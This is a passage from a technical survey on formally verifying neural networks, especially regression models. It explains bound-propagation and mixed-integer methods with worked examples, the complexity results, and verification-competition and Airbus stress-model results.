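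Loosening a tolerance is legitimate when the application justifies it, but proves little if the only reason is that the network failed. In the electricity benchmark, both the disturbance and the permitted violation were adjusted by testing whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. This is a sensible way to build hard problems for verifiers, and the winning tool of 2026 still refuted 6 of the 69 instances. But a threshold chosen this way depends on how the network performs, and a safety case needs one based on what the grid can withstand.

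### When the input is an image

An engineer can write down ranges for a bearing's sensor values, but a camera image consists of thousands of pixel values, and no formula describes the set of all images of a runway from a given position. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications usually approximate the set of realistic inputs by small regions around the training examples. For images, such a region covers slight changes to each pixel but not the view from a metre to the left, where most pixels can be very different.

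Researchers get around this by placing a generative model in front of the network. The generator g takes a description of the scene, s, and a few extra numbers, z, which stand for variations such as lighting, and it produces an image. The network c then processes that image. The verifier treats the pair as a single network with few inputs and tries to prove a statement of this form:

For every s in S and every z in Z, c(g(s, z)) lies in the permitted range B(s).

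Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks of this kind. In the first, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Two parameters describe the scene, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading angle. Two more numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the environment. The network's output must stay within a band around a simple linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and refuting one. Within the regions covered, the proofs allow engineers to replace the network with the linear formula plus a margin when they analyse the aircraft's motion. The proofs alone do not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

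In the second benchmark, a network estimates the distance to a vehicle. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the distance that the generator received as its input. The two best tools settled 20 of 21 instances and refuted the property in 12 of them.

These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the stated inputs, which is far more than any test set contains. They extend to real images only if, for every photograph a camera could take in state s, some z in Z makes the generator produce the same image. No generator meets this condition exactly. If the generator was trained only on photographs of dry taxiways, for example, the proof does not extend to snow. A refutation can also be misleading, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. In the distance benchmark, the network under test is the discriminator, which was trained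 alongside the generator by scoring its images. The two networks may therefore be more consistent with each other than with a real camera.

One way to weaken the assumption is to let every pixel of the generated image vary by up to ε in the statement to be proved. A photograph then only has to be within ε of some generated image at every pixel. Engineers can test this on a sample of photographs, but the sample gives only statistical evidence that it holds for the camera's other photographs.

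### Tools and languages

A clear property can still be hard to verify. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network with 234,136 parameters to output the two coordinates of the centre of a Lego road in images from a small robot car. The property to verify was local stability with an absolute tolerance. α,β-CROWN, which has since won the 2026 competition, could not handle this regression task without modification. Of four other verifiers, two rejected the network's operations, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown".

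Another tool did compute output bounds, but they were so wide that they were almost useless. When each normalised pixel value could change by 0.001, the bounds on the horizontal coordinate were 9 and 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. With a change of 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. Training the network with the stability property as an additional goal barely changed the bounds. Bukhari and colleagues see the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to its input. The tool may equally be the cause, since a verifier's bounds can be much wider than the range of outputs the network produces.

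Verifiers have improved since then. The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN supports the layer types that caused problems in 2024, and was one of the seven tools that settled every Collins instance.

The language for writing specifications was another obstacle. Most tools read VNN-LIB, whose first version could describe only one run of one network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the one-line definition of local stability grows to a couple of thousand lines for a set of small images, and that the format had no formally defined meaning. Such files are hard to read, so a mistake in one can go unnoticed and lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

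These limits particularly affected regression networks, because their permitted output often depends on the input. The taxiing benchmark needed an extra connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a layer that calculates the linear formula. The electricity benchmark has the grid's equations, including their sines and cosines, built into the network. In both cases part of the specification is hidden in the network file, and an error there changes what the verifier proves.

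VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification, so it can express many comparisons between two runs directly. All benchmarks in the competition's main track had a version in the new format. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could read most of these versions and used the old format for the rest. The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the stated limits by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both answers might count as correct. Now the input has to meet its conditions exactly. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof.

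Two research languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users write specifications at a higher level and translate them for the verifiers. CAISAR can pass one specification to many verifiers. Vehicle works with far fewer, but it checks before verification that input and output sizes match, and it can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the surrounding system. Both can load a dataset and apply a property to each point, so users don't have to copy thousands of test inputs into the specification.

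## How a verifier proves a bound on the output

There are infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1, so no program can try them all. A verifier instead calculates limits that provably contain every output the network can produce for inputs in a given region. If those limits satisfy the specification, the proof is complete. Methods differ mainly in how tight the limits are and how long they take to compute.

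A small property of the squaring network, f(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), is enough to compare the verification methods. Between 0 and 1, a number's square never exceeds the number itself, so the network should satisfy f(x) ≤ x, which means g(x) = f(x) − x should never be positive. We can calculate by hand that g(x) is −0.5x up to x = 0.5 and 0.5x − 0.5 above it. It therefore ranges from −0.25 to 0, and the property holds, with equality at x = 0 and x = 1. A verifier has to establish this without a graph, because nobody can draw one for a network with hundreds of inputs.

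### Interval propagation

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network. Suppose each input x_j of a layer lies between l_j and u_j. Before the activation function, unit i of the layer computes z_i = Σ W_ij·x_j + b_i, and this value lies between

- lower limit: Σ W_ij·l_j over the positive weights + Σ W_ij·u_j over the negative weights + b_i
- upper limit: Σ W_ij·u_j over the positive weights + Σ W_ij·l_j over the negative weights + b_i

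A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU of the squaring network outputs a number between 0 and 1. The second receives a number between −0.5 and 0.5 and outputs one between 0 and 0.5. So f(x) lies between 0 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is exactly its true range. But −x lies between −1 and 0, so the method proves only that g(x) lies between −1 and 1, not that g(x) ≤ 0.

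An upper limit of 1 would require x to be 1 inside f and 0 in the term −x. Interval propagation allows this because it does not track that both terms depend on the same x. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes the general theory behind such methods, abstract interpretation, which dates from the 1970s and underlies tools that check aircraft software. The analysis replaces the set of possible values with a larger, simpler set. Anything true of every value in the larger set is also true of every value in the original, so the method is sound. However, it can raise false alarms, where it fails to confirm a property that is true.

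### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

Linear relaxation gives tighter limits because it keeps track of how each number depends on the input. Let z be the number that enters a ReLU and y the number that leaves it, and suppose z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then y = z. If u ≤ 0, then y = 0. Otherwise the sign of z is undecided, and the relaxation replaces the ReLU with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

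Together they describe a triangle. Its two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU, and its upper side joins the graph's endpoints at z = l and z = u. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), this is the smallest convex region that contains the graph when only the range of z is known.

In the squaring network, x is never negative, so ReLU(x) = x. Only the second unit is undecided, with z = x − 0.5, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5. The upper side of its triangle is

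ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5·(x − 0.5 + 0.5)/1 = 0.5x

Therefore f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5x = x, which proves the property. This works where intervals failed because the limit on the second unit is a multiple of x, so the verifier can subtract x from it exactly.

### CROWN's backward pass

A verifier could pass all the triangles to a solver for linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear objectives and constraints. For large networks this is slow. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a faster method called CROWN. It keeps the upper side of each triangle but replaces the two lower sides with a single line, y ≥ a·z, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper limit on the output, it works backwards:

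1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each undecided ReLU in that layer with a line. Use the upper line if the ReLU's weight in the sum is positive and the lower line if it is negative.
3. Express the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is an inequality f(x) ≤ A·x + c that holds for every x in the region. If each input can move by up to ε from a central point x₀, the right-hand side is at most A·x₀ + ε·Σ|A_i| + c, so computing this final bound needs no solver. A lower bound works the same way with the upper and lower bounding lines swapped.

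The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must first run the same procedure for the units of every earlier layer. For m layers of n units each, the total work grows as m²n³, which is manageable and does not depend on how many signs are undecided.

The slope a of the ReLU's lower line affects how tight the final bound is. For the squaring network, the line gives g(x) ≥ 0.5x + a·(x − 0.5) − x = (a − 0.5)x − 0.5a. With a = 0 or a = 1, the minimum of this expression on [0, 1] is −0.5. With a = 0.5, it is −0.25 for every x, which is the true minimum of g. Zhang and colleagues set a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, but it rules out a = 0.5, the best slope here. Ladner and colleagues explain that α-CROWN, the successor to that method and part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bounds.

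Relaxation can also fail badly. The spiked squaring network adds three terms to f:

20,000·ReLU(x − 0.24995) − 40,000·ReLU(x − 0.25) + 20,000·ReLU(x − 0.25005)

The terms cancel everywhere except in the spike, so the output never exceeds 1.125. The upper lines for the two positive terms add up to 30,000x. CROWN's standard slope of 1 for the middle term gives a proved limit of 10,000 on the output, and the best slope lowers it only to 7,500.25. Both limits are correct but too high to prove that the output stays below 2. Losing this kind of cancellation may also explain the wide limits that Bukhari and colleagues obtained for their robot car.

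### Exact encoding as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU exactly with one additional variable s, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − l·(1 − s), y ≤ u·s, with s = 0 or s = 1

If s = 0, the last inequality and y ≥ 0 give y = 0. If s = 1, the second and third inequalities give y = z. The verifier writes these inequalities for each undecided ReLU, adds the linear equations between layers, and uses a solver to maximise or minimise the output.

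In the squaring network, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the two upper inequalities for the second unit become y ≤ x − 0.5s and y ≤ 0.5s. With s = 0, y is 0 and x is at most 0.5, so g(x) = −0.5x. With s = 1, y is x − 0.5 and x is at least 0.5, so g(x) = 0.5x − 0.5. The solver finds that g ranges from −0.25 to 0 in both cases.

If s may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the two upper inequalities gives 2y ≤ x, or y ≤ 0.5x. This is the upper side of the triangle again, so linear relaxation amounts to dropping the requirement that s be a whole number. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that the relaxed encoding is as tight as possible for a unit with one input. With more inputs, it can be looser. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At the corner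 (1, 0), the unit outputs 0, but the relaxation allows 0.25 because it uses the range of the sum and not the shape of the input region.

Solvers rely on these relaxations to avoid trying every combination of zeros and ones, so the tightness of l and u strongly affects their speed. Limits of −100 and 100 for the second unit would be correct and would leave the exact answer unchanged, but the relaxed problem would then allow y to be as large as 0.5x + 49.75. Tight limits also reduce the number of variables, because only units of undecided sign need a variable like s, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out. The squaring network needs one such variable on [0, 1] and none on [0.6, 0.8].

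### Branch and bound

If the limits for a region are too loose, a verifier can divide the region and calculate new limits for each part. This is branch and bound:

1. Calculate limits on the output for the whole region. If they meet the specification, stop with a proof.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs. If one violates the specification, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat the procedure for each part.

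A verifier can split the problem by the sign of an undecided ReLU's input z, with z ≤ 0 in one part and z ≥ 0 in the other. The unit is then linear in each part. The verifier can instead cut the range of one input in half. For the squaring network, a cut at x = 0.5 does both and leaves no unit undecided. The network is linear on each half, so the minimum of g(x) is exactly −0.25 and the maximum is exactly 0.

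Splitting on the sign of x − 0.25 lowers the proved limit on the spiked network's output from 7,500.25 to 1.125, the true maximum. For x ≤ 0.25, only the unit that starts the spike is still undecided, and relaxing it gives an output of at most 4.5x, which reaches 1.125 at x = 0.25. For x ≥ 0.25, the limit is also 1.125.

| Method | Proved range of f(x) − x, squaring network | Proved upper limit on the output, spiked network |
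|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1 to 1 | 30,001 |
| CROWN, standard slopes | −0.5 to 0 | 10,000 |
| CROWN, best slopes | −0.25 to 0 | 7,500.25 |
| Relaxation after one split | −0.25 to 0 | 1.125 |
| True value | −0.25 to 0 | 1.125 |

Splitting by sign always finishes in principle. Each split fixes the sign of at least one undecided unit, so a network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n parts, and a linear program solves each part exactly. Many sign combinations never occur. The spiked network has four undecided units and therefore 16 combinations, but only five are possible because the units switch on in a fixed order as x grows.

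Cutting the input range into pieces offers no such guarantee if the verifier computes limits by interval propagation alone. On a piece from 0 to b, with b below 0.5, interval propagation gives g(x) ≤ 0.5b. This bound is positive however small b is, so the verifier could keep halving the piece forever without proving f(x) ≤ x. It could prove f(x) ≤ x + 0.001, since pieces of width 0.001 are narrow enough.

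Splitting input ranges works best when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of every input once creates 2^d boxes for d inputs, which is 32 boxes for five inputs but about 10^65 for the 216 inputs of the Airbus stress model. Networks with many inputs therefore usually need splits by sign.

A good verifier also postpones splits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The program, also called Reluplex, at first allows a unit's output to differ from the ReLU of its input. It then repairs these mismatches one by one and splits on a unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units often tightened the limits enough to decide all the others. Newer tools combine more of these methods. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN runs bound propagation on graphics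 processors inside a branch-and-bound search, adds inequalities to tighten the relaxation, and uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks.

### A number as well as yes or no

For a classifier, the verifier bounds the difference between two classes' scores. Only the sign of the difference matters, since a positive difference means that the label stays the same. For a regression network, the size of the bound is also useful because it is in the units of the output, such as hours or degrees. The verifier can therefore report the tightest tolerance it can prove.

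Suppose it has proved that the output stays between L and U for all inputs within ε of x₀. The network is then locally stable at x₀ with the tolerance

δ = max(U − f(x₀), f(x₀) − L)

For the squaring network with x₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the output is 0.25 at x₀ and stays between 0.2 and 0.4 for inputs within ε of x₀, so δ = 0.15. If a tool returns only yes or no for a proposed δ, an engineer can find δ by repeatedly halving the range of candidate values. Ten runs narrow δ to about a thousandth of the initial range. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of search for classifiers to find the largest ε for which the label provably stays the same.

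A proved upper bound may be far above the true maximum, so it helps to search for large outputs too. Any output the network produces is a lower bound on the maximum. For the spiked network, the input 1 gives an output of 1, and relaxation without splits gives an upper bound of 7,500.25. The true maximum lies between them, and the gap is wide, so more verification is needed to narrow it. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a tool based on this principle, combining a local search with a global search that uses a mixed-integer program.

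Many regression properties concern a difference between outputs. In the Airbus stress model, for example, each of 81 outputs must change by no more than a set amount when the inputs change. Ducoffe and colleagues encode the negation of this property by giving each output two switches, one for exceeding its upper limit and one for falling below its lower limit, and requiring at least one of the 162 switches to be on. A solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, all 81 outputs stay within their limits. This checks the whole property in one run, but finding how close the outputs can come to their limits takes a separate maximisation and minimisation for each output.

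If both inputs, x and x′, can vary, the verifier also has to track how they are related. For the squaring network on [0, 1], computing separate intervals for f(x) and f(x′) proves only that the outputs differ by at most 1, even when x and x′ are within 0.1 of each other. In that case, the true limit is 0.15.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also stated the best-known theoretical limit on verification. Given a ReLU network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether some input and its output satisfy all the conditions is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial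 time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

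1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The sum over m clauses therefore equals m exactly when every clause is true.

The remaining difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5. If all three terms are 0.5, the clause counts as true although none of them is true. Katz and colleagues added ReLUs to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that these ReLUs let through every value between 0 and 1. They repaired the proof with the expression ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also filled a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. A counterexample can serve as evidence only if it can be written down in reasonable space, which the original proof did not establish. In the new proof, one guesses which ReLUs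 are active, then uses a linear program to check whether a counterexample exists for that guess.

Sälzer and Lange's version for a single hidden layer has one real-valued output, so it applies directly to regression networks. For n variables between 0 and 1, the output is

y = Σ [ReLU(0.5 − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − 0.5)] − Σ ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Each variable contributes at most 0.5, and only at 0 or 1, while each false clause subtracts 1. For the single clause "A or B or C", the inputs (1, 0, 0) give 1.5, (0, 0, 0) give 0.5, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) give 0. In general, y reaches n/2 exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether y stays below n/2 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness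 of checking one output against a threshold to any input region with linear boundaries and full dimension.

### What the hardness result does and does not imply

If P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every ReLU network. This worst-case result does not identify the hard networks or show that training tends to produce them. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because this also limits the number of sign combinations to try.

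In practice, a verifier can need far fewer cases than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. One such network could in principle require 2^300, or about 10^90, cases. One property set an upper limit on a numerical score, and Reluplex proved it for 41 of the networks with about 1.5 million splits in total. It ran out of time on the other four.

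Verification can still be hard when a network has few inputs. One simple method is to list every region on which the network is linear. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(h·d). This is polynomial in n if d and h are fixed, but for five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the expression is about 10^51. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

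Froese and colleagues show that approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Even an engineer who would accept a bound up to ten times the true maximum therefore has no guarantee of getting one quickly.

The networks in these proofs have artificial weights, such as exactly 1 and 0.5, but verification can remain hard when the weights are slightly random. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows this mathematically by adding small random noise to every weight and bias. The proof starts from formulas that either can be satisfied completely or violate at least a tenth of their clauses under every assignment. The difference between the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and so does the total effect of the noise. With noise of standard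 deviation 1/2,048, the difference almost always exceeds the noise's total effect, so verifying the noisy network still distinguishes the two cases. A verifier that was fast on average over the noise for every starting network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all problems in NP, which most experts consider impossible. The paper does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, only that irregular weights are not enough to make every network easy.

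### Complete and incomplete methods

Interval propagation and CROWN are sound but incomplete. They run in polynomial time, but return "unknown" if their limits are too wide to prove the property. If P ≠ NP, the hardness result makes incompleteness unavoidable for any sound polynomial-time method, because one that proved every true property would solve the NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound by sign are complete, apart from rounding errors in the software, but may take exponential time.

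Between these extremes, more computing time gives tighter bounds. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) replaces a network with a smaller one whose weights are intervals, then solves a mixed-integer program for the smaller network. The smaller network's output range contains the original's, and the paper's experiments show the trade-off between computing time and precision.

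In practice, engineers usually run the faster methods first. Ducoffe and colleagues checked the stability of one version of the Airbus model at 1,000 test points. A search for counterexamples refuted the property at 448 points. CROWN then proved it for 529 of the remaining 552 in about two seconds, and the mixed-integer program proved the last 23 in 307 seconds, which was 96 percent of the total time. The whole sequence took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 for the mixed-integer program alone.

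### What "unknown" and a timeout mean for a safety argument

An "unknown" result leaves open whether the property holds. The property may be true but the computed limits too loose to prove it, or it may be false and the search may have missed the violation. A complete verifier that times out also leaves the question open. For example, Reluplex ran out of time checking that one of the collision-avoidance networks never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, so its 2017 result didn't establish whether the network could do so.

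A safety argument must therefore treat every unresolved case as unproved. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition likewise gave no points for an "unknown" or a timeout, while a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150.

The resolved cases are also an unreliable guide to how often the unresolved ones violate the specification. If a verifier's upper limits are typically 5 hours too high, it can prove that an estimate stays below 100 hours when the true maximum is 90, but not when it is 98. Networks and regions that come close to violating the specification are therefore more likely to stay unresolved. If 95 percent of cases are proved and the rest time out, violations could be far more common among the remaining 5 percent.

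A verifier that stops branch and bound early still gives a valid bound on a regression network's output. At every stage, the largest upper bound among the current parts of the input region holds for the whole region. If the specification allows a steering error of 2 degrees but the verifier has only proved that the error is below 3 when it stops, the engineer can rely on the 3-degree bound and check whether the vehicle could tolerate it.

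The parts already proved also remain valid. If the verifier was splitting the input ranges, it can list the boxes on which it has proved the property. The engineer can spend more time on the remaining boxes, retrain the network, or exclude the unproved boxes from the operational design domain. Exclusion works only if the surrounding system can detect inputs from the excluded boxes and respond safely.

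## How large a network and how wide an input region can be certified

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020, is the best public measure of what verifiers can do. Its organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. In 2026, most tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and on most benchmarks they had between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per instance.

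*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 1,551. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if none of these settles the instance, so almost half of the instances needed no branch and bound.

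The 94 percent solve rate does not predict how a verifier will perform on a new network. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. Some proposers made their benchmarks harder by removing instances that basic methods could solve, while others simplified their networks so that the tools could read them. A solve rate is informative only when given with the size of the network and the input region.

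### Results on regression tasks

Ladner and colleagues report the following results for networks whose outputs are numbers.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Input region | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Neighbourhood of one demand profile | 68 of 69 |
| Learned database indexes and related system models | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | Chosen input intervals | 194 of 194 |
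| Collision-avoidance scores | 13,000 | 5 | Parts of the range of possible encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| Randomly generated lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The whole square from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |

On the power-flow networks, which predict how to run an electricity grid, α,β-CROWN solved 68 properties, proving 62 and refuting six, and left one open. Vibecheck solved 66, the next tool 48, and SuperSimple 17. Results on these networks vary so much between verifiers that one tool's failure is weak evidence that a property can't be solved by another.

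The database benchmark also includes networks that estimate how many records a query will return and networks that choose the quality of a video stream. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, which limit the prediction error or require monotonicity. However, a real learned index is a tree of small networks, in which the first network's prediction selects the next one to run. Verifiers handle this kind of switch badly or not at all, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to do the same job, and the proofs apply to that network rather than to the tree.

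Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Each network computes five scores from five numbers that describe the encounter, and the lowest score determines the advice to the aircraft. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 and refuting 47. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 instances in the published list. The networks have not changed since 2017, so the improvement is real, but it reflects faster hardware as well as better algorithms, and developers have had years to tune their tools to these networks.

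A new benchmark tested whether the collision-avoidance scores are monotonic, and four tools refuted all 50 properties. Each refutation is a pair of inputs between which a score moves in the wrong direction. It is hard to judge how serious the violations are because they may be tiny, the ideal scores may not be monotonic either, and the organisers had not yet received a description of the benchmark when they published the results. Engineers should still not assume that these networks' scores are monotonic.

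Only the last two rows of the table have a region that covers every input the specification is meant to cover. A safety certificate for a controller is a network that marks which states of a machine are safe, and the verifier has to check it in every state within the limits. Three tools completed this check on all 12 instances, but the networks had at most six inputs and 4,000 parameters.

### The Airbus stress model

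The Airbus stress model is closer to an ordinary engineering problem, and Ducoffe and colleagues published enough detail to show where the computing time goes. Airlines usually plan structural maintenance as if every aircraft in a fleet had a similar, demanding flight history. A fast model of stress would let them use each aircraft's own history. The network has 216 inputs for the external loads, two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs each, and 81 outputs for the stresses, with about 77,000 weights and biases in total. The versions tested were research prototypes.

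The property is local stability. When each load varies by up to 5 percent of its value, an output between −10 and 10 may change by at most 1, and an output outside that range by at most 5 percent. If any of the 81 outputs can change by more than this, the test point counts as unstable.

This tolerance drops abruptly above an output of 10. An output of 10 may move by 1, but an output of 10.1 may move by only 0.505. Most counterexamples occurred at outputs larger than 10. The 5 percent rule may also be too strict for even the true stress to satisfy. Suppose one load contributes 50 to the true stress and another contributes −20, for a total of 30. If the first contribution grows by 5 percent and the second shrinks by 5 percent, the stress rises by 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, or almost 12 percent. A perfect surrogate would fail at this point, so the share of unstable points is not an error rate.

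Before adopting formal methods, Airbus sampled random inputs around each test point, which was slow and covered only part of the neighbourhood. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced this with an attack called projected gradient descent, then CROWN, then an exact mixed-integer solver for the points still undecided. The attack searches for loads that push each output above its upper limit or below its lower limit. It takes up to 20 small steps in the direction that changes that output fastest, while keeping every load within its 5 percent range.

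Ducoffe and colleagues trained five versions of the network, for between 2 and 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and published full results for two of them on 1,000 test points.

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable points, all found by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Stable points proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Stable points proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three methods | 16.6 s | 320 s |
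| Time for attack, then exact solver | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time for CROWN, then exact solver | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The combination is faster because the attack and CROWN quickly settle points that, for the 500-epoch version, would take the exact solver about 780 seconds. Subtracting these times from one another shows that the exact solver alone takes about 520 seconds on the 448 unstable points, 260 on the 529 points that CROWN can prove, and 307 on the last 23. The attack takes less than 12 seconds, because each step requires little more than running the network and computing a gradient, and CROWN takes about two.

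For the 500-epoch version, they can't shorten the work on the last 23 points, which take the solver about 13 seconds each. For the 2-epoch version, only four points reach the solver, and they take four seconds in total. The combination is therefore 16 times as fast as the exact solver for the 2-epoch version but only about three times as fast for the 500-epoch version.

Longer training made CROWN less effective and did not make the network more stable. About 44 percent of the points were unstable after 2 epochs and 45 percent after 500. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that stability has to be part of the training objective. They also expect more stable networks to take longer to verify, because the attack will find counterexamples for fewer points.

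The whole study ran on an Apple M2 Pro processor with 32 GB of memory, and no run reached the limit of 300 seconds per point. An engineer can therefore get a complete answer for a network of this size with modest time and hardware, provided the question concerns small neighbourhoods of chosen points. The test points follow the training distribution, so the sample also supports the estimate, with 95 percent confidence, that the 500-epoch version is stable at between 52 and 58 percent of points from that distribution.

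### Why the number of parameters misleads

VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is about 1,800 times as large as the Airbus model, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties in the 2026 competition, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. Each property concerns one photograph in which selected pixels may change, from a single pixel to the whole image (150,528 values). When only one pixel can change, the input region has very few dimensions, and the outputs of most of the network's units barely change.

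Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six seven-layer image classifiers with a method designed to make verification easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, including 14 percent of those for one network. A competition benchmark drawn from these tasks, with extra weight on the slow ones, was among the hardest of 2026. The best tool solved 38 of its 60 instances.

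Timeouts can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label cannot change within a given radius. With a radius of 2 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255, one of Kaulen's networks reached a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent, and a wider version reached 60.3 percent. Some images remained unresolved after up to 1,000 seconds each. If all of them were safe, the figures would be 72.6 and 74.6 percent, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two.

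### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of inputs that can vary often matters more than the number of weights. The lattice networks in the first table have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. With so few inputs, splitting the input ranges works well, and five tools solved all 32 instances. This approach is impractical for a power-flow network with 402 inputs.

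A wider region makes each relaxation looser. If the number entering a ReLU lies between −r and r, the upper line of the relaxation passes r/2 above the true value at zero. Doubling r doubles this gap, and the next layer's weights can amplify it. More units also become undecided as the region grows. This is one reason many successful proofs cover tiny regions. In a benchmark from indoor robotics, classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters must keep the same label when the camera moves, for example, 0.01 millimetres in either direction or turns 0.00025 degrees. The best tools solved 99 of 100 instances. Covering one metre of camera movement with such 0.02-millimetre intervals would take 50,000 proofs.

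Verifiers often call a ReLU unstable if its sign is undecided over the region, and the squaring network shows how much such units matter. On [0, 1], its first unit computes ReLU(x), which always equals x and needs no relaxation. But for every x,

x = 0.5 + ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)

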